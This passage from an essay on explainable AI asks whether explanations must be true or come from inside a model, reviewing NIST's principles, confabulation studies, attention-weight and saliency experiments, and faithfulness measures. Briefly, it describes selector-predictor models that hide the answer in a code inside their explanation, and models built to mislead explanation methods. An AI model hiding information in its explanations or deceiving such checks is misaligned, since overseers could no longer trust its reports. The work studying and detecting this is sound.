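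Accuracy can also be a matter of degree. Phillips and colleagues describe tests in which researchers delete the pixels that an explanation marks as most important and measure how much the classifier's score changes. The results fall along a range, so a factive definition would need a cutoff below which an account stops being an explanation. That cutoff is hard to set. A neuroscience professor, for example, gives students less detail about a finding than she gives colleagues, and gives her parents even less.

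The accuracy principle is looser than it sounds. Phillips and colleagues use "process" to mean the procedures, design and workflow behind a system, including its documentation and information about its data. A correct description of the training data could therefore satisfy the principle without telling an applicant why the model refused her. None of the four principles concerns where the information comes from, and Phillips and colleagues accept methods that only query a system from outside.

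The drawback of the broad definition is that a system can supply an explanation for every decision even if all the explanations are false. Phillips and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explanation of a risk score could lead to a miscarriage of justice, and they say that a system that fails on accuracy is less valuable. But a supplier who advertises that its product "provides explanations" may be claiming only that it meets the first principle, while most customers will assume that the explanations are true.

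Haga and Vickers (2020) raised this problem in *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, a response to NIST's draft. They proposed renaming the first principle "Supporting evidence", since all four principles are about explanations. They also noted that an ordinary reader would expect a "meaningful" explanation to be accurate, and asked for guidance on what an explanation should contain. NIST kept both names. The new name for the first principle would have reduced the drawback of the broad definition while keeping its advantage. An auditor could still have counted inaccurate explanations, but a supplier that met only the first principle would have had to advertise "supporting evidence".

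Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), in *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, wanted the first principle to include accuracy. They also said that an explanation should ideally distinguish the features that drive a prediction from those merely associated with it, which would exclude the analyst's income rule. They further suggested that a person who has the explanation should be able to reach the model's decision independently. The income rule passes that test for 970 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, so this suggestion cannot replace the one about features.

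### People who cannot report their own reasons

People often explain their own decisions wrongly, and we still call what they say an explanation. One argument for a loose definition is that we should not demand more of machines.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who published a review of such errors in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings displayed in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying general beliefs about what causes such behaviour. An onlooker could apply the same beliefs, so the shoppers' explanations had no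 better source than an onlooker's guess would have.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons, some of which mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Those reasons cannot have caused the original choice. Less specific reasons, such as a nice smile, might have applied to both faces.

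Phillips and colleagues review this and similar research and call people's explanations of their own decisions "largely unreliable". They also cite a finding that signs of a decision can appear in the brain up to ten seconds before the person is aware of it. That is weaker evidence, because a person can be right about what influenced a decision even if it began unconsciously. Haga and Vickers advised NIST to cut the comparison with humans. They objected that it covered only human weaknesses and mixed up novices with experts, and they suggested comparing AI systems with teachers and journalists instead. But NIST's comparison is about how people report the causes of their own decisions, and a teacher explaining a complex topic is not doing that.

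John Zerilli and his co-authors argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard to machines. They said we accept a judge's reasons without asking what her neurons were doing, so we should not require a machine to reveal its inner workings. Uwe Peters replied in 2022 that people who give a reason for a decision often try to act consistently with it afterwards, and that giving reasons does not affect machines in this way. Suppose a loan officer tells a customer that he refused her because of her income. Even if this was not his real reason, he will feel some pressure to approve the next applicant who earns more. If a lender's model refused her because of her postcode, and a separate program told her it was because of her income, the model would go on refusing high earners from that postcode.

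Machines also make it easier to meet a higher standard. An investigator can rerun the lender's model with a different postcode, but cannot return a loan officer to the same circumstances to assess a different applicant.

The human studies can also support the opposite conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson learned why the shoppers preferred certain stockings by varying the stockings' position, not from what the shoppers said. Anyone who models machine explanations on human ones, as Wick and Thompson did, has to consider that a fluent and sincere account may contain no information about the decision.

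### Useful falsehoods in science

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law explains why halving a gas's volume at constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure.

Some philosophers think that AI explanations can work the same way. Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that XAI should aim at understanding, and that this would let researchers relax the requirement that explanations be true, which is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that we can treat surrogate models as idealised scientific models. Critics object that a surrogate only rationalises the original model's decisions, since it works completely differently. Fleisher replies that idealised models also misrepresent what they describe,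 and that people still gain real understanding from them.

This is a good argument against requiring explanations to be strictly true. Suppose the lender's model also uses age, but age changes only 2 of 1,000 decisions. The statement "The model refuses everyone in the postcode and approves everyone else" would then be false. It would still be strange to deny that it explains the refusals, since it is right about the postcode and omits only a factor that hardly matters.

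The income rule errs differently because it gets the main factor wrong, and it would still do so if its fidelity matched the postcode rule's. Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, for example at very high pressure, whereas people who receive a surrogate model usually don't know where it fails.

Emily Sullivan agrees that a falsehood is not a problem merely because it is false. In 2024, she proposed a framework for deciding whether the distortions in an AI explanation are successful idealisations or are deceptive. She found that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations fell short, and suggested how to improve them. So the comparison with science doesn't excuse the existing methods. It favours requiring an explanation to be approximately true about what matters, as the manipulationist account does, but has no bearing on whether the definition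 should specify the source.

### Help in checking the answer

Sometimes a user needs to know whether an answer is right but doesn't care how the system found it. If a program says that 8,051 is not a prime number, the most useful thing it can add is that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can check the multiplication, whether the program found these factors by trial division, by a cleverer method or in a table.

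By 2023, explanations had rarely enabled people and AI systems to do better together than either could alone. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed that year that an explanation helps someone making a decision with AI advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. If so, a faithful account of the AI's computation might be useless for this purpose, and an account unrelated to the computation might be ideal.

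The argument is strongest when answers are easy to check. A loan officer cannot check a prediction that an applicant will default, because nobody will know for years whether it was right. Even with evidence that refusing the loan was a sensible business decision, the applicant would not know why the model rejected her application.

An explanation may give relevant information about a prediction without helping anyone check it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) took forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and calculated how much each input had contributed. Language models turned these importance scores into short texts. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then acted as readers and judged how far off each of 60 forecasts was: by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30%, or by more. They were right 41.7% of the time when given the inputs,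 the importance scores and the forecasting model's general error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when also given the text, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Always answering "5–15%" would have been right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48%.

In an earlier study by the same group, texts produced in the same way had scored highly for plausibility and coherence. The importance scores were calculated exactly from the forecasting model, so an outside source did not cause the failure. In another task, where the inputs were unlike anything the forecasting model had learned from, the texts made the readers less likely to flag its predictions as unreliable. All of these readers were language models, and people might have done better.

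Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues went further in separating explanations from the computation. In work published in 2018, they recorded people explaining their moves aloud while playing the video game Frogger. They trained a neural network to translate a game-playing program's situations and moves into similar sentences. They called this rationalisation, because it explains the program's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. The sentences are quick to produce and easy for an onlooker to follow, but their content comes from what human players said, not from how the program chose its move. If the program waits because it has failed to detect a safe gap in the traffic, the network might still produce the sentence "I'm waiting for a gap."

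In a later paper, Ehsan and Riedl argued that XAI does not need a single definition, because developers, users and regulators mean different things by the term and settling on one meaning too early could hold back research. That is reasonable for a research field but less helpful to a hospital writing a contract for a diagnostic system. If the contract only asks for "explanations", the supplier can deliver rationalisations when the doctors expected to learn what the system had detected in the scan. The hospital needs to specify the kind of explanation it is buying, even if others define explanation differently.

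### Many explanations that work equally well

If many explanations of the same thing are equally good, there may be little point in a definition that picks out the true one. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) proposes producing a set of explanations and combining them.

Li illustrates the problem with 10,000 simulated credit scores, calculated as 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation. The four inputs vary independently. Li trained several kinds of model to predict the scores, all with low error, and used SHAP to calculate the average size of each input's effect. The true averages can be calculated from the formula. For example, the number of inquiries is spread evenly between 0 and 10, so it is on average 2.5 away from its mean, and the average size of its effect is 2.5 × 15 = 37.5.

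| | Inquiries | History | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

All five models agree on the two most important inputs, but two of the models reverse the order of the remaining inputs. Li concludes that we cannot tell from limited data which explanation is true.

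But these are explanations of five different models, and each row may be correct about its own model. Someone refused by the convolutional network would want the figures for that network, even though they are further from the formula than the random forest's. Li calls explanations "faithful" when they match the true relationships in the data. In Chen and colleagues' terms, such explanations are true to the data, while an explanation of a refusal needs to be true to the model.

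Li also proves that a small change in the population can expose an explanation's errors. The income rule, for example, is wrong about 30 of the lender's 1,000 applicants. If applicants like those 30 replace a tenth of the population, the rule is wrong about 3% of the remaining nine-tenths and all of the new tenth, or 0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7% of the population. Its fidelity falls from 97% to 87.3%, although the model has not changed.

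Li takes the theorem to show that no simplified explanation can stay faithful in every population. However, the theorem assumes that the explanation is systematically wrong about some group of cases. In the original example, the explanation "The model refuses everyone in this postcode and approves everyone else" is not systematically wrong about any group, so no change in the population can make it false.

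Under Li's definition, too, an explanation must be close to the true one to belong to the set, and a model that receives it as an input must make nearly the best possible predictions. Li tested how closeness to the truth affects usefulness by asking GPT-4o to predict the simulated credit scores. Less accurate explanations were still useful, but the true one was the most useful. GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation.

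To prove that such a set exists, Li assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot lead to nearly perfect predictions by accident. This assumption is plausible when the inputs are independent, as they are in the simulation, but it fails when two inputs always vary together. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an example of this failure, in which a surrogate has perfect fidelity but uses the wrong input.

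Several explanations can be true of the same model, and it can matter which one a person receives. Martens and colleagues give an example in which a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan amount. The bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Both explanations are true, so requiring truth would not stop the bank from choosing the one that suits it. Preventing that would also require the bank to disclose how it chose, or to let her ask about gender herself.

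### Empty explanations

A loose definition relies on recipients, or someone acting for them, to reject bad explanations. Several experiments have tested whether people notice when an explanation contains no information.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports a classic study in which an experimenter asked 120 adults at a university photocopier for permission to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

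| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour, but didn't help at all for a large one. Popular accounts often leave out the result for the large favour. A blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), quotes a news headline claiming that the word "because" can make a speaker 50% more influential. That figure presumably comes from the small favour, where giving an empty reason persuaded only five more people than giving none.

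The result may not be reliable. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further photocopier experiments, with 42 and 96 people, which did not replicate it. In another of its experiments, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they must have been paying some attention to the reason.

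In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the idea with software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw detailed ones that mentioned calorie needs and the system's certainty. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the second and all ten in the third. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the first group chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

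These results are only suggestive because each group had ten people, and all thirty participants had a background in IT. The empty explanations also weren't completely empty, since one claimed that the user would get the best result by following the recommendation. That claim may be why four people chose the salad.

Eiband and colleagues also used no algorithm. Their mock-up displayed a prepared set of meals, so the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. The experiment therefore compared empty explanations with detailed fictional ones. Participants trusted the fictional ones at least as much as the empty ones and had no way of discovering that they were false.

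Later studies disagree about how easily explanations win trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and found that fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A faithful explanation could have this effect too, if the classifier really does recognise objects by strange details.

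The largest of these experiments on people using software measured learning as well as opinions. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary workers to claim their US state pension. After each practice problem, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got an explanation that reflected how the pension calculator worked, another got an explanation with no new information, and the third got no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help. The two groups with explanations rated them as equally satisfying, but the group with informative explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than the group with empty ones. Its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group with no explanations, but it earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either other group.

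So people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of whether it is good. Requiring the explanation to be true or to come from an inside source would not solve the problem alone. "We need your age because the algorithm uses it" can be true, and an engineer can read it directly from the code, but it tells the user almost nothing. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation, because otherwise researchers cannot know whether people are responding to the content or just to the presence of an explanation.

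## Does an explanation taken from inside the system describe it correctly?

Someone can read a number from inside a network and still give a false account of what the network did. The number may be accurate but mean something different from what they think, or it may hardly depend on what the network has learned. Experiments between 2018 and 2021 found both problems in widely used explanation methods. Researchers still disagree about how to test whether an explanation is true.

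### Attention weights

In 2019, many systems for processing language were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. For each word, such a network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The networks in these experiments read in both directions, so the hidden state for one word can carry information about all the others. An attention mechanism then gives each hidden state a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum

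s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ,

where h₁ is the hidden state for the first word and α₁ is its attention weight.

Researchers often coloured each word according to its weight and presented the result as an explanation. If "waste" has a high weight in a film review that the network classes as negative, the picture suggests that the word led to that classification.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading in two ways. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: its gradient (how fast the output changes with the word) and how much the output changes if the word is deleted. They ranked the words by each measure and calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. For a simpler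 network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. For one negative review, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the output was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01. The original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. However, when a network had classified a patient as diabetic from hospital notes, changing the weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes were very strong evidence.

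Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was the mixing of words in the hidden states. Suppose a network turns the weighted sum s into a probability that the review is positive, and that "waste", "of" and "time" contribute −4.0, −4.2 and −3.9 because each hidden state already reflects the whole review. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of −4.01 and a probability of 0.018. Moving the high weight from "waste" to "time" gives −3.94 and 0.019. If the network had processed the words separately, the contributions might be −6, 0 and 0. The same change of weights would then raise the sum from −4.8 to −0.6 and the probability from 0.008 to 0.35. The attention weights are good indicators of the important words only in the second network, although both networks calculate and use them in the same way.

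### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by Jain and Wallace's comparison with other importance measures, but not by the experiments with altered weights. A network calculates its attention weights using parts that are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

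Their objection to changing weights by hand is stronger against the search for alternative weights than against the shuffles. Changing an intermediate value is the usual way to test whether an output depends on it, as in an interchange intervention. If most shuffles leave the output almost unchanged, the output did not depend much on which word had the high weight. But finding one unusual set of weights that preserves the output does not show that most sets would.

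Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first forced a network to give every word the same weight. This hardly reduced its accuracy on two news datasets, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from that alone. On one diabetes dataset it varied a good deal for negative cases, which made the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less impressive.

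In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network, an adversary, to imitate the first network's outputs while using attention weights as different as possible. This addressed their own objection, because the alternative weights came from a trained network. On the IMDb film reviews, one adversary's outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that networks with very different attention can produce nearly the same outputs, but found the effect smaller than Jain and Wallace had suggested.

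Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that looked at each word without its neighbours. The table shows the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Where the weights came from | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
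| The original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| An adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than equal weights did, and on three of the four datasets they helped much more than the adversary's weights did. The original weights therefore pick out words that are informative about the right answer, which makes them true to the data, in Chen and colleagues' terms. This result does not show that the recurrent network relied on those words, which is the claim Jain and Wallace disputed.

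Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of why the model made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that other authors, including Rudin and Mark Riedl, use the word for a plausible account that need not be faithful. In that sense, finding a second explanation does not discredit the first, and the way to judge either is to ask people. The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that Jain and Wallace's requirement made sense under the stricter meaning, and warned anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" to take the adversaries seriously. Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that their other importance measures were not the ground truth.

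Later work supports caution about attention but shows that its faithfulness depends on the network. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, agreed with the criticism of attention in recurrent networks, but found that adding a word-level training objective made attention more credible as a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many such mechanisms. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still considers raw attention weights insufficient evidence of what caused an output, and recommends removing components to see what they do. Chlenski and colleagues' comparison of language models also supports caution, since attention revealed little about the effect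 of deleting sentences.

### Pictures that survive scrambling

Attention weights are at least numbers that the network used, but some other explanations are calculated from the network's internals in ways that depend surprisingly little on what it has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so the highlighting should change if it explains the network's decisions.

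Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, since their pictures hardly changed when the whole network was random. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but sets negative ones to zero as it works backwards through the network. The results look much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a classifier. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer has little reason to doubt it.

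Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The scores are 0, 0, 3 and −2. If scrambling changes the gradients to −3, 1, −2 and 4, the scores become 0, 0, −2 and 4. The signs have reversed, but a picture that shows only the size of each score still highlights the last two pixels, because the first two have the value 0. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. The shape of a bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, although the signed scores no longer agreed with the originals.

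Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, which would look reasonable to anyone unaware that the network had never learned what a zero looks like. They argue that if a method's pictures stay the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, the pictures cannot have explained the relation between scan and diagnosis.

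*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation and proposed a modification that removed much of the bird's remaining outline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls passing the test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. But a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that displayed a network's weights as coloured squares would pass, because scrambling the weights would change every square.

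### Selections that carry the answer

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. A selector reads the whole input and chooses a small part of it, and a predictor receives only that part and gives the answer. Because the rest of the input never reaches the predictor, many researchers called the selection faithful by construction. Jain and Wallace had mentioned models like these as a promising alternative to ordinary attention.

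Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* what can go wrong when the selector and predictor learn together. They trained L2X, an existing method of this kind, to recognise handwritten digits from a single selected pixel. It was right 96.0% of the time, though nobody could recognise a digit from one pixel. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

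A lender's selector could do the same. Suppose it passed on only an applicant's age when it had classified her as a refusal, and only her employer when it had classified her as an approval. The predictor could then give the right answer from which fact it received, without using her actual age or employer. The lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that the predictor received only her age, and she would wrongly conclude that her age had counted against her.

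The training does not discourage such codes. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the answer, the input has at least as many features as there are possible answers, and training penalises longer selections, the best solution never selects more than one feature, which need not be related to the answer.

They identify a related problem with inputs that determine which other inputs matter. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, the model should rely on heart imaging. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was normal, so the explanation leaves out troponin even though it mattered for every patient.

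Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether models that highlight words encode their decisions in the positions of those words. They gave a separate classifier only the positions and asked it to predict the model's decision. For one model of film reviews, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a model whose selector and predictor were trained separately, it was right 54.23% of the time. They acknowledge that the positions could carry this information without the predictor using it.

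A selection can mislead even without a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The selector might base its decision on "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor because that word leads to the same answer, regardless of what a reader would infer from it. A user would see a reasonable explanation and never learn that "Iran" had influenced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest having the predictor decide from the full text first, and presenting the highlighted words only as evidence for its decision.

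Jethani and colleagues propose detecting codes with EVAL-X, a separate model trained to predict the answer from randomly chosen parts of the input. Because the choice is random, it contains no code for the model to learn. If EVAL-X cannot recognise the digit from the pixel that L2X selected, the pixel's value did not contain the answer. A checking model trained on L2X's own selections could learn the same code as the original predictor and so fail to detect it.

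### Measuring faithfulness

Fidelity, the share of cases in which two models agree, applies only when the explanation is itself a model. Two other common measures test highlights. Let f(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer for an input x, and let r be the part of x that an explanation highlights. Then:

- **Comprehensiveness** = f(x) − f(x without r)
- **Sufficiency** = f(x) − f(r alone)

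A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it should keep the model from reaching the answer, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the highlight alone should be enough to produce the answer.

For a refused low-income applicant from the invented lender's postcode, we can compare an explanation that highlights her postcode with one that highlights her income. The model is certain to refuse her, so f(x) = 1. A test that removes her postcode has to replace it with something. The middle columns use the postcode of a random applicant, which leads to refusal 20% of the time. The last two columns use the postcode of a random low earner, which leads to refusal 190 times in 210, or 90.5% of the time.

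| Highlight | Comprehensiveness, any applicant | Sufficiency, any applicant | Comprehensiveness, low earners | Sufficiency, low earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.905 = 0.095 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Income | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.905 = 0.095 |

When the replacement postcodes come from any applicant, the measures clearly favour the postcode explanation, even though the surrogate rule based on income had a fidelity of 97%. When they come from low earners, the measures barely distinguish the true explanation from the false one. The model and the explanations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tester's choice of replacement postcodes.

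Text has a similar problem, because a sentence missing its important words may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such tests can also remove useful context, or detect only one kind of dependence between an explanation and a prediction. Still, the tests don't need access to the model's internals, so an outsider can use them to check an engineer's explanation.

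### What the tests assume

In their paper on defining faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that most tests rest on one or more of three assumptions. They describe other researchers' practice and do not necessarily endorse it.

**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, and a surrogate model is unfaithful if its decisions differ from those of the model it explains.

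The lender's case is a counterexample to this assumption. Suppose again that the postcode and a low income always go together. One model refuses people because of their postcode and another because of their income, and they agree on every applicant. A faithful method should explain the two models differently, but under the assumption it would count as unfaithful, while a method that gave income as the reason in both cases would pass. The models would disagree about a low earner from another district, so the assumption could be limited to models that agree on every possible applicant. Even then it could fail, because a blacklist of addresses and a table of default rates could still lead to the same decisions by different steps.

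This also affects the attention dispute. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial network that gave nearly the same outputs as the original network with very different attention. Under the model assumption, this is evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. But the adversarial network has its own weights and may have reached its outputs in a different way, in which case its attention should also be different.

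**The prediction assumption** is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such decisions differently. One test adds a constant to every input value and checks whether the explanation changes even though the decision does not. But similar decisions on similar inputs can have different reasons. For example, a lender might refuse everyone in one postcode and everyone who has ever missed a payment. If two neighbours on opposite sides of the postcode boundary submitted almost identical applications, the lender could refuse one for her address and the other for a single missed payment, so their explanations should differ.

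The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps and tests that delete the most important words both rely on it. It fails for functions such as XOR, where changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the other input is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1, so neither input contributes independently.

None of this makes the tests useless. It does mean that when an explanation fails one, the fault may lie in the assumption.

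### Why people cannot judge by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation, and people who don't understand it can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. Comparing an explanation with the words that people consider important has the same problem, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake should differ from a sensible person's reasoning.

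If an image classifier labels a picture "horse" and a heatmap highlights a caption in the corner, the explanation method may be faulty, or the classifier may have used the caption. Nauta and colleagues report this ambiguity as a common objection to judging explanations by eye. A sensible heatmap can also be wrong, because a faulty method could highlight the horse even though the classifier used the caption.

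The rule against human judgement goes too far if it excludes people who know how the system works. An engineer who has read the lender's code can tell that the income rule is false, while the applicant still needs someone to explain her refusal. Researchers can also build a small model whose workings they know and check whether an explanation method describes it correctly. The rule is right about people who see only the explanation, which includes most people who receive one.

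Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which fits the attention experiments well. Attention agreed with other importance measures much better in the simple network than in the recurrent one, and changing a network's attention affected its output more when the network had found evidence of diabetes than when it had not. The question "Is attention an explanation?" has no single answer for these cases, but a researcher can report how faithful attention was in each. Nobody has settled how faithful an explanation must be, and Jain and Wallace admit that the required strength of a correlation is subjective.

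### Consistency and disagreement between tests

When an explanation is a text, researchers can't test it by deleting it from the model's input, so they often change the input and check whether the explanation changes along with the answer. Sun reports that Parcalabescu and Frank objected to many such tests in 2024 because they measure only whether a system's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the same internal computation produced the answer and the explanation.

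Suppose the lender writes its refusal letters with a separate program that has its own copy of the postcode rule. If a tester changes an applicant's postcode, both the decision and the letter change. The two will agree in every such test, even though the letter program doesn't use the model. The letter is true for now, but it could become outdated if the model changes, like the canned text of early expert systems.

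Parcalabescu and Frank are therefore right that consistency does not reveal an explanation's source. But in this example, consistency shows that the stated reason matches what the decision depends on, which is what the applicant wants to know. Their objection matters more for claims about the steps inside the model, because an outside test cannot distinguish between two sets of steps that produce the same results. An outside test may also be vulnerable to deliberate deception, because a developer can build a model to mislead standard explanation methods.

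The weaknesses of individual measures would matter less if the measures agreed. *Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that introduced or used automatic evaluation measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. It reports that there is no consensus on which to use and that different explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model's decision. These conflicts don't always mean that a method is wrong, because importance methods define "contribution" differently.

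Sun trained language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness, then tested whether their scores on other measures also improved. Some of these measures alter the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before an answer and check whether the answer changes, while others try to remove the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights. Gains on one measure that alters the text did not reliably carry over to other measures of that kind, and the relationship between the two kinds was uneven. Sun concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. Another possibility is that some partly measure side effects. Sun cites a 2026 finding by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that removing irrelevant or shuffled content from a model can also change its score substantially.

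Sun reports that highlighted words with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the documents supplied with a question. A developer who calls an explanation "faithful" should therefore say which test it passed, because a user may rely on a property that the test did not measure.

### What an inside source is worth

An outsider can correctly explain a refusal by resubmitting the application with a different postcode, so a true explanation does not have to come from inside the system. The experiments on attention, image highlighting and selection show that coming from inside the system does not guarantee that an explanation is true, either. A definition that required only content from inside the system would accept the Guided Backpropagation picture, because it is calculated from the network's weights.

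A defender of such a definition could make it stricter by requiring that an explanation change when the process changes. This would exclude Guided Backpropagation but not attention weights or selected pixels, which do depend on what the network has learned. Statements about these can be accurate ("the weight on this word was 0.8", "the predictor received only this pixel") without showing why the model gave its answer.

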